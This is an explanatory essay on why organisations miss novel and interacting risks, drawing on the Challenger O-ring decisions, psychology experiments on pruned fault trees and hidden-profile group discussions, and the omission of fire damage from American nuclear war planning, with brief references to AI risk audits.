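# Why organisations fail to anticipate new and interacting risks, from nuclear weapons to advanced AI

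## What it means to miss a new or interacting risk

Organisations that run nuclear reactors, airliners, weapons or large AI systems keep lists of what could go wrong. Staff estimate how likely each hazard is and write a procedure or build a safeguard for it. This works reasonably well for listed hazards that act alone, but badly for hazards missing from the list and for those that do little harm separately but a great deal together. Sociologists and engineers have studied accidents caused by such hazards for decades, and much of what they have found concerns the organisation more than the machine. Different teams, contractors and regulators each knew something about the parts, but nobody was responsible for combining what they knew.

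### Terms

A risk driver is a condition that makes a harmful outcome more likely or worse. A hard frost on the night before a rocket launch is a risk driver, and so is a launch date that nobody wants to move.

A novel risk is absent from the lists and models an organisation plans with, whether or not someone elsewhere knows of it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) retells a case from American health care in which developers built a model to find high-risk patients. They worried about bias, yet they used past spending as their measure of illness, so Black patients, who spend far less on care for the same conditions, looked healthier than they were. The developers had planned for bias but missed this way it could arise. A novel risk may therefore be an old danger. An organisation's settled view of what counts as a problem, which the scholar Lynn Eden calls an organisational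 frame, can keep even a well-known hazard off its list.

Interacting risks are risk drivers whose combined effect differs from what separate assessments would predict. For example, a sedative and an opioid painkiller, each safe at its usual dose, can together stop a patient's breathing. Similarly, Kroll and colleagues stress that a machine can fail even when every component meets its specification.

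In his theory of accidents, Charles Perrow calls a system "tightly coupled" if one event quickly forces the next and leaves little time to intervene. In 2024, for example, one badly formatted update to a popular security program stopped computers around the world, which in turn stopped parts of the transport network and the financial markets.

Compartmentalisation is the division of knowledge, responsibility and communication among units, so that no unit sees how the parts combine. If one contractor at a chemical plant services the valves, another services the alarms, and neither reads the other's log, both can be out of order in the same week without anyone noticing.

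### Structural secrecy and the Challenger O-rings

Such divisions create what the American sociologist Diane Vaughan, in her chapter of NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), calls structural secrecy: an organisation's structure conceals the seriousness of a problem from the people responsible for oversight. Division of labour, hierarchy and paperwork are enough to cause this, even if nobody intends it. They affect both whether a finding reaches people and what people take it to mean. The engineers closest to an anomaly decide what it means, and their superiors receive that conclusion without the doubts behind it.

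Her case is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters after rubber O-rings failed to seal it. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the temperature at lift-off was 36°F (2°C).

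NASA had an elaborate procedure for catching such risks. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) describes its four levels. Contractors certified their own parts in writing at Level IV. Project managers at the NASA centres endorsed them at Level III, the shuttle programme manager at Level II, and a senior headquarters official at Level I. In July 1985, after a seal had failed in a nozzle joint, the booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it for six flights in a row. The responsible officials at Levels I and II knew of neither the constraint nor the waivers. Meanwhile, an increasingly frustrated task force of engineers was running pressure tests on the joint, but it did not report to Level II. The readiness papers for Challenger's last flight were several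 inches thick but did not mention the O-ring problem.

On the evening before the Challenger launch, 34 people in three places held a teleconference about the cold. Thiokol's engineers wanted to wait, but their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. Vaughan adds that no one told a safety representative about the call. This was normal practice because safety staff heard of a problem only after the engineers had classed it as serious.

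Both the organisation's structure and people's choices to keep quiet contributed to this failure. Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle project manager at NASA's Marshall centre, confirmed to the Rogers Commission that he had decided not to take the matter to Level II, although his deputy had advised him to. NASA's history of the centre, *Power to Explore*, records the Commission's view that managers "had known (or should have known)" about the hazard. Vaughan told Columbia Magazine that she too had suspected misconduct until she read the original records, where she found an agency consistently following its own decision procedure. That procedure left the decision about going to Level II to Reinartz alone.

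### Counting the pairs

When an organisation divides its risks among teams, most pairs of risks can end up with no single team responsible for both. Suppose it lists thirty risk drivers and divides them among six teams of five. There are 30 × 29 ÷ 2 = 435 possible pairs. Each team has 5 × 4 ÷ 2 = 10 pairs of its own, so the six teams cover 60. The remaining 375, about 86 per cent, involve drivers from two different teams.

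Merging teams still leaves most partners outside the team. With three teams of ten, 20 of the 29 partners are outside (69 per cent), and with two teams of fifteen, 15 of the 29 are (52 per cent).

The sum ignores the fact that most pairs do not interact at all. If one pair in twenty mattered, there would be about 22 to worry about, and roughly 19 of those would cross a team boundary if they were spread evenly. They probably aren't, because sensible managers put things that affect each other in the same team. The true share is therefore likely to be lower than 86 per cent, at least for the interactions that someone knew about when drawing up the teams. Interactions among three drivers make the problem harder. Thirty drivers form 4,060 triples, of which only 60 lie inside one team, and no staff could examine the other 4,000 one at a time. These counts also cover only the drivers on the list,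 and a single unlisted driver would add thirty more pairs.

The 86 per cent figure therefore counts places to look and does not measure how likely an accident is. There is little hard data on where real failures occur. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026) reports that the most severe and least covered failures of teams building AI agents arise at organisational boundaries, as the arithmetic would suggest, but this result comes from a synthetic environment and depends on how its designers scored the failures. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says more cautiously that evaluations of individual AI systems might miss risks that emerge when systems meet existing institutions, and that audits of whole systems and organisations are not yet common in AI.

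### Three ways to miss a risk

Missed risks differ in who knew about them. A risk is unimagined if nobody had thought of it, and knowledge of it is unpooled if someone knew but the people deciding did not. The risk is overridden if the people deciding knew and went ahead anyway. Kroll and colleagues draw similar distinctions in their list of reasons organisations underestimate risk, which includes limited imagination, fragmented or concealed information, and a failure to account for interactions.

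The remedies have little in common. A wider search might turn up an unimagined risk, and better reporting might pool what people already know. Neither does much about a risk that managers have heard about and accepted. In that case, somebody needs the authority to stop the decision. At Silicon Valley Bank, for instance, the risk department ran a stress test that showed the bank's bonds were vulnerable to rising interest rates, and responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, depositors ran, and the bank collapsed.

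Real cases rarely fit only one of these descriptions, and Challenger fits all three at different times. Thiokol's analysis had predicted that the joint would close up under pressure. In 1977 engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor, and the joint opened instead. The flaw was more or less unimagined before that test. Afterwards, engineers at Marshall knew about it but the shuttle programme's most senior managers did not, so the knowledge was unpooled. On the evening before the launch, managers at Thiokol and Marshall listened to the case for delay and overrode it.

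The Rogers Commission thought it "highly unlikely" that the senior officials would have launched had they known all the facts. That may be right, but the managers one and two levels below them knew most of those facts and were content to fly, which is some reason to doubt that information alone would have been enough to stop the launch. Any verdict of this kind should specify a date and who counts as a decision-maker.

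### Hindsight, and what was written down

"More or less unimagined" is hedged because Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, told the Rogers Commission that he and his colleagues had had "quite a debate" about Thiokol's analysis before any test. He may well have remembered correctly, but he was speaking in May 1986, after the Challenger disaster, and people who know an outcome tend to overrate how foreseeable it was (hindsight bias).

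Hindsight affects which documents investigators read as well as what people remember. After an accident, investigators know which part failed, so they pull every document about that part. The files of any large engineering programme contain doubts about many parts. When the doubts that came to nothing are left out, the remaining one reads like a clear warning that somebody failed to pass on. A risk that nobody had imagined, or that a single engineer had half imagined, then looks like one the organisation missed because people didn't pool what they knew.

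Vaughan, in the NASA volume, warns against "the luxuries of retrospection" for this reason. Many parts of the shuttle had anomalies on every mission. When a flight with little or no O-ring damage followed one with damaged O-rings, the engineers would conclude that they had fixed the problem. NASA's list of critical items was so long that each entry seemed less serious.

One way to guard against hindsight is to check what people wrote before the event. For the O-rings, the first written warnings came eight years before the accident. On 21 October 1977 Ray submitted a report that called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". A memorandum of 9 January 1978, which Ray wrote and his branch chief John Q. Miller signed, called shims to tighten the seal "mandatory" to prevent hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure". A year later the two sent a second, angrier memorandum. The Rogers Commission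 found no reply to either, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

The passages the Commission quotes from those memoranda describe a joint that opens under pressure and do not mention cold. Thiokol's engineers made the connection with cold later, from an earlier flight with bad gas leakage and from data on how well the rubber sprang back, and they gave NASA their written temperature limit only on the eve of the launch. The joint's weakness had been on paper since 1977, but the decision-makers had only a few hours to consider it together with the cold.

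Written evidence has its own weaknesses, including a bias towards people who write memos. Pieces of foam insulation had been hitting the shuttle orbiters for years before one struck Columbia's wing and led to its loss in 2003. Vaughan found no trail of worried memoranda about the foam like the one about the O-rings. People had seen the damage but had treated it as a maintenance issue. A written warning can also be too general to use. In *NASA Revisited* (2006), Vaughan recalls that the last paragraph of her 1996 book on Challenger predicted another accident because the same organisational causes were still at work. She was right, but engineers could not have used her prediction to decide which part to inspect.

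It helps to ask how specific the document was, who received it, and how many equally stern documents about other parts were in the same files. The last question is the hardest to answer, and investigators seldom try. It is also a reason to take some care with Kroll and colleagues' claim that the hazards behind famous disasters were "well-known beforehand". The claim holds for the O-rings, but as a general rule it fits poorly with their own remark, taken from Perrow, that designers who had foreseen a failure would probably have changed the design to prevent it.

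### What dividing the work is good for

Organisations would lose a lot if they stopped dividing work among specialists. Ray could object to the joint because he was a specialist with time to think about one joint. The movement was about fifty thousandths of an inch, a little over a millimetre, and a generalist with thirty risk drivers to watch would probably have missed it.

Security is another reason. A person who knows about only one component of a weapon can leak or lose information about only that component, so weapons laboratories restrict information to those who need it and accept that this will prevent some useful conversations.

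Independent checks require some separation by definition. A reviewer who shares a team's data, budget and assumptions will tend to share its mistakes, and two such safeguards can fail from the same cause. The Rogers Commission approved of the extensive and deliberately redundant safety, reliability and quality functions that NASA had during the Apollo programme, and found that they had since become ineffective. The introduction to the section on culture in NASA's 2006 volume summarises the work of the political scientist Todd La Porte, who counts redundancy, decentralised decisions and outside "watchers" among the things that keep hazardous operations reliable. Kroll and colleagues also favour partly overlapping responsibilities, but note that the overlap creates coordination problems.

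*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could cause a civilisational catastrophe, states that divided responsibility supports effective checks when roles and powers to intervene are clear, but becomes a weakness when consequential activity falls outside everyone's role. People who check an organisation's work need independent funding and authority, and they need to be told about problems. In 1986, NASA's safety staff drew their funding from the organisation they were checking, and nobody called them on 27 January, the evening before the Challenger launch.

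## Experiments on missing causes and unshared information

Hindsight makes it hard to learn from accidents alone how people miss risks. In an experiment, the researcher decides beforehand which causes to leave off a list, or which facts each person gets, so nobody has to work out afterwards what the participants could have known. Since the 1970s psychologists have tested whether people notice that a list of causes is incomplete, and since the 1980s whether a group can combine facts that its members hold separately. Most participants were students with little at stake, so applying the results to reactor operators or weapons laboratories requires some care.

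### A fault tree with branches missing

A fault tree is a diagram that starts from an unwanted event and branches into its possible causes. Engineers rely on them for systems too new or too complex to have much of an accident record. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how much the way a fault tree is drawn affects people's estimates. They used a familiar event, a car that fails to start.

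The full tree had six named branches: battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. Each listed specific faults, such as lights left on with the motor off. A seventh branch covered all other problems.

In the experiment described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), participants imagined 100 trips delayed by a starting failure and estimated how many of the delays each branch of the tree had caused. Ninety-three students saw the full tree. Another 29 saw a "pruned" tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without battery, fuel and other engine problems. The instructions for all three groups included a warning that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

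Students who saw the full tree attributed 39 per cent of delays to starting, ignition and mischief, and 7.8 per cent to "all other problems". Students who never saw those three branches should therefore have attributed 46.8 per cent to "all other problems", but on average they attributed 14 per cent. They assigned the difference to the branches they were shown, raising the battery's share, for instance, from 26 to 43 per cent.

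| Who saw a pruned tree | Branches missing | "Other" should have been | "Other" was | Part of the missing share that reached "other" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

A second study by the same researchers gave the same result and also found, more worryingly, that people who saw a pruned tree thought starting failures of any kind were less likely. If this carries over to a company's list of risks, a short list could make the whole operation look safer than a long one would.

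The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and 13 similar mechanics judged the full tree for comparison. Slovic and colleagues call the first group "almost as insensitive as lay persons". That seems a little harsh, since with the same branches missing, the mechanics moved 41 per cent of the missing share to the right place and the students moved only 16 per cent. The groups were small, so part of the gap may be due to chance. But *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, which describes two later experiments on the same bias, also reports that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, although even they did not adjust completely.

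### Why people underrate "all other problems"

Slovic and colleagues summed up their result as "out of sight, out of mind" and attributed it to availability, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested this explanation against two others, ambiguity and credibility. To isolate availability, they varied how credible the cover story was and separately observed people generating causes of a fault.

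Ambiguity means that the boundaries between categories are unclear. Someone who thinks of a bad connection in the starting system, and finds no branch for it, might reasonably file it under "battery" and so would not have forgotten the cause. Credibility concerns trust in whoever drew the diagram. A reader who believes a competent person drew it can infer that anything important is probably on it, and that "all other problems" must be a small category.

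The best remedy for an organisation depends on which explanation is right. Prompting staff to think of more causes would help if the problem is availability, but it would do little for people who had thought of the cause and put it in the wrong category. The credibility explanation is the most uncomfortable because it suggests that the participants were being fairly sensible. An official list of risks signed by several departments gives readers more reason to assume it is complete than a psychologist's handout does.

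The word "should" is also a problem, because the 46.8 per cent comes from other students' guesses, which the researchers did not compare with repair records. The experiment therefore shows that people are inconsistent, but not which diagram brought them closer to the truth. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler later proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, and that a more detailed description of the same event generally gets a higher probability. "Death due to an accident" tends to seem less likely than the same category spelled out as traffic accidents, drowning, electrocution and any other accident. If they are right, the full tree may have led people to overestimate the probability of the causes it named.

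Slovic and colleagues noted that naming a hazard can push estimates too high. Their example is recombinant DNA research. Its leaders publicised some remote, hypothetical dangers and soon regretted it, because the debate lost sight of how hypothetical the dangers were. Adding entries to a list therefore doesn't guarantee better estimates, but it gives people a chance to investigate each entry, which they can't do for a cause nobody has written down.

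### How a group can miss what its members know

Meetings are often called to pool what people know, but a group discussion can fail to bring out a missing cause even when someone in the room knows it. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) describes a simple case of this problem. Psychologists now call it a hidden profile, because the facts that favour the best option are scattered among the members and no member has all of them.

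Three people, X, Y and Z, must choose between options A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, and all are equally convincing.

| Member | Facts for A | Facts for B | Prefers before the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | a1, a2, a3 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| Y | a1, a4, a5 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| Z | a1, a6, a7 | b1, b2, b3, b4 | B |
| All three together | a1 to a7 | b1 to b4 | A |

Everyone arrives preferring B because they each know four facts in its favour and only three in favour of A. If they told each other all they knew, they would all prefer A, by seven facts to four. X would need to hear only two of the four facts that Y and Z hold separately to have more reasons for A than for B.

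A fact known to three people is more likely to come up than a fact known to one, because any of the three can mention it. Suppose each member independently mentions each fact they know with a probability of 0.3. A fact that all three know then comes up with a probability of 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. The expected number of facts mentioned is 0.66 + 6 × 0.3 ≈ 2.5 for A and 4 × 0.66 ≈ 2.6 for B. On average, the conversation slightly favours B even though nobody is hiding anything or arguing unfairly. More thorough groups do better, because the expected number of facts for A exceeds the number for B once each member mentions more than about 38 per cent of what they know.

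Stasser and Titus expected a further bias, because people tend to recall and mention facts that support the option they already like, and in this example everyone already likes B.

### The original experiment and what followed

In the experiment, students in groups of four chose among three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had the best profile, with eight good points against four each for B and C, and all three had four bad points. In some groups, every member read all of this information. In the others, each member read about only two of A's good points but all four of A's bad ones. The rest of A's good points were spread among the other members, so each group as a whole still had all the information.

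When every member had read all the information, 83 per cent of 18 groups chose A, compared with 18 per cent of 38 groups when the information was divided among the members. The instructions had told all participants that their colleagues might hold different information.

The discussions did not help. When the researchers had slanted the reading in favour of B, 61 per cent of members preferred B before talking and 75 per cent afterwards, while support for A fell from 25 to 20 per cent. After the meeting, people remembered more of the winner's good points than before, although most of the groups had known those points from the start. Only seven groups with scattered facts chose A, and in each of them at least two of the four members had favoured A before the discussion.

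Later work largely confirms this. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) pooled 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years. They found that groups whose information was divided among members were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups decided better when they discussed more of the facts that only one member knew. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found the same pattern in groups of three that had to pick which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time discussing the facts everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of the decision.

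Sharing facts does not guarantee a good decision, because people tend to judge a new fact by whether it fits the choice they have already made. To measure the effect of this bias alone, psychologists gave the additional information to individuals working by themselves and compared them with real groups. They estimated that almost half of all groups would fail to solve a hidden profile even if members exchanged every relevant fact and coordinated perfectly. A shared database, or a rule that everyone must circulate their findings, would not fix this part of the problem.

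### Dissent, real and assigned

Stasser and Titus thought disagreement might help, and tested this in their first experiment. In some groups, two members had read a file slanted towards B and the other two a file slanted towards C. These groups argued about B and C, and only 12 per cent of them chose A, slightly worse than the groups that had started out agreeing.

A larger experiment in 2006 had a different result. Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Felix Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hiring decision with four candidates. Groups whose members all arrived with the same wrong favourite hardly ever chose the best candidate. Groups whose members initially disagreed did better even when every member was wrong, and better still when one member was right from the start. The two results are hard to reconcile fully, but Stasser and Titus had only 17 groups in that condition, and members split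 two against two between B and C had little reason to bring up A.

If genuine disagreement helps, a manager may try to create disagreement by appointing a devil's advocate, whose job is to attack the group's favourite option. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups using devil's advocacy made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but had more personal friction, which might make a good decision harder to carry out. The benefit may also shrink when a group needs it most, which is when the facts are more strongly stacked against the best option.

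In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues compared an advocacy procedure with unstructured discussion. The procedure helped groups discuss more unshared information, but they also discussed more of the information that every member already had.

A devil's advocate seems to be less effective than someone who really disagrees. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared an authentic dissenter with several versions of a devil's advocate, and the authentic dissenter prompted more solutions, and more original ones, than any of them. One plausible reason is that colleagues can discount an objection when they know the speaker has to make it. It therefore makes sense for managers to look first for people who already disagree, and to appoint a devil's advocate only if there are none. Neither helps if managers override the objection, as they did with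 Thiokol's engineers before the Challenger launch.

### Saying who knows what

An easier remedy is to tell a group which member has special knowledge of which subject. Garold Stasser, Dennis Stewart and Gwen Wittenbaum tested this in 1995 with groups of three solving a murder mystery. Each member had extra clues about one suspect, and more of these unshared clues came up when the experimenters told the whole group who had extra clues about whom. Telling only the experts, in private, was not enough. People apparently need to know that a colleague is an expert before they ask them questions or take their unfamiliar claims seriously.

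*Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, which draws on a 2004 review by Wittenbaum and colleagues, also recommends asking people to recall relevant information before the meeting, since this makes them more likely to mention facts that only they know. This takes a few minutes and a sheet of paper. In the worked example above, it would raise the chance that each member mentions each fact, and a modest rise is enough to tip the conversation towards A.

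Both methods depend on somebody knowing which knowledge is relevant. An organiser who announces that one engineer is the expert on seals and another on weather has already partly recognised that seals and weather might be connected. If nobody has thought of a risk, the organiser does not know which experts to invite.

### Imagining that the failure has happened

The "premortem" is meant for those harder cases. Before a project starts, its members imagine that it has already failed badly, and each writes down reasons why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method, and the scientific evidence usually cited for it is an experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, published in 1989.

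Mitchell and her colleagues asked people to explain events, varying whether the event was in the past or the future and whether its outcome was certain. Certainty had a larger effect than timing. People wrote longer explanations, with more concrete episodes, when they took the event as settled. Whoever runs a premortem should therefore tell participants that the project *has* failed, rather than ask how it *might* fail.

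Klein wrote in 2007 that this kind of imagining makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. The experiment doesn't show this, because people explained made-up events and nobody could check whether their reasons were correct. The extra reasons on a longer list may or may not include the one that matters.

Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem more directly in 2010 by having people evaluate a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced people's confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did. Because overconfidence is common, this is useful if the plan is poor, but a good plan might lose support in the same way. Neither experiment compared the dangers people imagined with those that later did harm, which is the comparison a safety manager would want.

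### From student groups to working organisations

The 18 per cent success rate in the hidden-profile experiment does not show how often real committees choose well, because Stasser and Titus arranged the facts so that members would start out wrong. They note that with less lopsided arrangements, a group could reach the best choice by following its members' first impressions. Nobody knows how often organisations face lopsided arrangements. They may well create them themselves, for example when the reassuring facts go into a briefing that everyone reads and each worrying fact stays in a different team's log.

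Groups whose members know each other also use information differently from groups of strangers. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave three-person groups a crime to solve. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same evidence. When single members held the critical clues, groups with at least two people who already knew each other did better. The strangers tended to add up their separate opinions, while the acquaintances pooled what they knew. This is encouraging for a team that has worked together for years, but less so for a meeting between two departments or between a contractor and its client, where the participants may barely know each other.

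Laboratory groups have other advantages over working ones. Lumen Learning's *Group Decision Making* notes that experimenters usually give groups more information than they would have in practice, so the results may not always generalise. Student volunteers also have no budget to defend and no boss present. But working organisations can take weeks over a decision, consult documents and run tests, which student groups cannot do.

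Field evidence on missing causes is older and less tidy, but it agrees with the experiments. The geographer Robert Kates, who studied people living and working on flood plains, wrote in 1962 that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses that managers thought worth worrying about. He attributed this partly to an inability to conceive of floods that had never happened. Specialists can also be too sure of their judgements. In a 1976 study described by Slovic and colleagues, seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50 per cent chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it.

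The same authors list accidents in which designers overlooked a path to disaster. The designers of the DC-10 airliner, for example, had not realised that a sudden loss of pressure in the cargo compartment could destroy vital controls. Hindsight shapes such lists too, but they do show that the problem also occurs outside experiments, among people designing real systems.

The faulty ignition switch at General Motors illustrates the problem of unshared knowledge, though it is only a single case. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which stalled the engine and cut power to the airbags. Engineers who treated the stalling as an inconvenience did not connect it with the airbags that failed to inflate. Patient Safety Solutions' *Lessons from the General Motors Recall Analysis* (2014) describes a company that did much of its work in silos, where an engineer might know one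 part well without understanding how it interacted with the rest of the car. The recall came in 2014, a decade after the first signs of trouble. Stasser and Titus brought together everyone who held a piece of the answer and asked them a question, whereas at General Motors somebody would first have had to work out that the people who knew about switches and the people who knew about airbags needed to meet.

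## Fire damage left out of American nuclear war plans

American nuclear planners knew from the start that atomic bombs cause fires, whereas engineers at General Motors did not see that a loose switch could disable an airbag. The 15-kiloton bomb (equivalent to 15,000 tons of TNT) that destroyed Hiroshima in August 1945 started a fire that burned 4.4 square miles within hours. Yet when planners worked out how many weapons they needed, they counted blast damage but not fire damage. They were still doing so in 2004, when Lynn Eden, a historian of nuclear policy at Stanford University, published *Whole World on Fire*, a study of how this happened. She summarised it in the American Physical Society's *Physics & Society* (2005).

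### Blast, fire and the planners' numbers

A nuclear explosion produces a blast wave and a pulse of intense heat. The blast hits a building as a sudden rise in air pressure, followed by violent winds. The heat lights countless small fires across a city almost simultaneously. These fires merge and heat an enormous volume of air. As that air rises, cooler air rushes in from all sides at hurricane force and feeds the flames. Physicists call this a mass fire, though it is more commonly known as a firestorm. Eden writes that nobody inside the area would survive. The great fires of London and Chicago advanced along a front instead of starting everywhere at once.

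According to Burr's annotated collection of declassified documents, *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (2004), analysts working for Air Force intelligence could predict blast damage with considerable accuracy by the early 1950s. They gave each target a vulnerability number based on how much blast it could take before suffering a stated level of damage. A later version, VNTK, included a letter to show whether pressure or wind was the main threat to the building, and a number to correct for the longer-lasting blast from a bigger bomb. Planners combined these with the weapon's power, the height of the explosion and the likely aiming error to calculate the probability that one weapon would do the required damage.

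If the calculated probability of destroying a target was too low, the planner could add a weapon. Suppose a plan requires a 90 per cent chance of destroying a factory, and one weapon has a 70 per cent chance. Two weapons that succeed or fail independently have a combined chance of 1 − 0.3², or 91 per cent, so the planner assigns two. If fire would raise the first weapon's chance to 90 per cent, the second is unnecessary, but a planner whose tables have no figure for fire cannot know that.

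### One weapon over Washington

Eden's main example is a 300-kiloton weapon, 20 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, exploding 1,500 feet (about 460 metres) above the Pentagon on a clear day. Less than a mile away, the blast would raise the air pressure by 36 pounds per square inch, about as much as directly below the Hiroshima bomb, which could cave in buildings. The blast would weaken with distance, but within tens of minutes a mass fire would cover 40 to 65 square miles (roughly 100 to 170 square kilometres). If the burned area were a circle, it would extend about 3.6 to 4.5 miles from the Pentagon. The passage that Burr quotes gives the larger distance as 6.4 miles, which is probably a slip for 4.6, since a circle with a 6.4-mile radius would cover 129 square miles.

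As nuclear weapons get more powerful, the reach of fire grows faster than the reach of blast. The distance at which blast reaches a given pressure grows with the cube root of the weapon's power. Heat weakens with the square of the distance, so in perfectly clear air the distance at which a weapon delivers a given amount of heat grows with the square root of its power. A weapon 20 times as powerful therefore causes blast damage about 2.7 times as far away and fire damage about 4.5 times as far away, which increases the area of blast damage about sevenfold and the area of fire damage twentyfold.

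Multiplying Hiroshima's 4.4 square miles by 20 gives 88, compared with Eden's 40 to 65. Her figures should be lower than 88 because the air absorbs some of the heat and a larger weapon releases it more slowly, so this rough check gives no sign that she exaggerated. She also cites a 1990 guide for the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon's office for weapons effects. The guide put the radius of fire damage at two to five times that of blast damage, which would make the area 4 to 25 times as large.

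### More weapons than the targets needed

Eden (2004) argues in *City on Fire* that planners who counted only blast damage could demand a far larger arsenal than necessary. Some officials suspected this at the time. In November 1960, a military assistant to Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates passed on Gates's concern that considering only blast had "perhaps increased unrealistically" the number of weapons required.

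Burr also reproduces a 1957 letter from John Morse, a naval captain at the Atomic Energy Commission. It describes a Pentagon study of "bonus" effects, meaning the damage planners tended to overlook. The study concluded that less powerful weapons could be enough if planners counted all their effects. According to Morse, the Pentagon "rigorously suppressed" the study and destroyed all copies.

The planners also set a very high standard for damage, so it is hard to say how many of the surplus warheads resulted from leaving out fire. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, complained in 1960 that even the wrecked facilities at Hiroshima would not have met that standard, although nobody could operate them afterwards. Burke had a stake in the dispute, since he regarded the new joint planning staff as an Air Force power play.

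Leaving out fire also lowers estimates of how many people would die. In May 2002 the United States wanted to warn India and Pakistan what a nuclear war between them would do. Its intelligence assessment for the warning estimated 12 million deaths, not counting deaths from mass fire.

### How planners came to think only blast was predictable

Eden attributes the omission of fire damage to the organisational frame within which the planners worked. She defines a frame as covering what counts as a problem, how an organisation represents the problem, which strategies it uses and what requirements a solution must meet. She adapted the idea from Wiebe Bijker's earlier work on how communities of engineers solve problems. In *Response to My Critics*, Eden (2006) explains that she starts from an organisation's history and goals because these determine which specialists it recruits.

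She describes a military briefing that shows how strongly shared assumptions can limit discussion. When someone in the audience asked how many people the war plan would kill, the officer replied, "What we're talking about here is counter-military operations," and continued.

The American focus on blast damage predates the atomic bomb. Before the Second World War, American air intelligence concentrated on destroying particular installations with high explosives. This emphasis survived even though American bombers later burned whole Japanese cities. After the war, survey teams went to Hiroshima and Nagasaki to measure blast damage to buildings. The physicist Harold Brode (2005), in *Book Review on Fire*, writes that several of the people who wrote the teams' reports were annoyed because fire damage made the blast damage harder to assess. They still documented the fires in detail.

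To turn the measurements into a method, the planners then relied on civil engineers who knew how structures respond to sudden loads, including Nathan Newmark, a professor at the University of Illinois. Brode notes that no comparable experts on fire took part. He spent the first few decades of his own career on blast, largely because that was what the planners cared about.

Nuclear tests widened the gap. John Lewis, who planned tests for the Defense Department until 1974, recalls in *Book Review on Fire* (2005) that experimenters studied how heat ignites materials but kept this work separate to avoid "unwanted synergy" between the effects. Before a test in Nevada on 17 March 1953, for example, the testers made a house highly fire-resistant to measure the blast better. Results from such structures gradually replaced the Japanese data, and the evidence about fire lost importance.

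Blast and heat are a clear example of interacting risks. A blast wave can start fires in buildings that the heat has not ignited, by breaking gas mains and electrical lines. The tests were designed to exclude this interaction, which made sense for measuring a single effect but made them a poor guide to what a bomb does to a city.

Each round of work on blast gave planners better figures, which made further work on blast easier to justify. Nobody had comparable figures for fire, so it seemed inherently unpredictable. Eden calls this process self-reinforcing.

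Some people did study fire. The Nautilus Institute's *Lynn Eden/Hal Brode Nuclear Correspondence*, an inventory of the two scholars' papers, lists a 190-page study of nuclear fire effects from 1964. It also lists reports of meetings in the 1960s and 1970s where civil-defence contractors discussed firestorms, and a memorandum on urban fire spread by the Air Force's own vulnerability analysts. The civil-defence researchers wanted to protect Americans from fire, and until much later no one was responsible for turning such research into a standard number for the war plan.

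The historian of technology Thomas Hughes (2006), in *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire*, suggests other explanations: planners found mass fire too horrible to contemplate, or feared that the public would. Eden replies that she looked for evidence of both and found none, though she accepts that a closer study of high-ranking officers might turn up more. She also rejects the idea that the Air Force ignored fire because it wanted more bombs. The suppressed study of 1957 is a little hard to reconcile with her position, although Morse mentions fallout in his letter, not fire.

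### Objections in 1960 and the planners' answer

Senior people heard about the danger of fire early. In 1952 three analysts at RAND, then the Air Force's civilian research arm, wrote that a five-megaton bomb on a city would produce a firestorm as far as four miles out. They presented their findings widely, including to President Truman.

In 1960 a new Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff drew up the first unified American plan for nuclear war. President Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, visited its headquarters and reported that the staff had neglected heat, fire and fallout. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the Chief of Naval Operations, told his admirals that there would certainly be many firestorms beyond the area of blast damage. Defense Secretary Thomas Gates also objected, but the administration was about to leave office and he had no time to pursue the matter.

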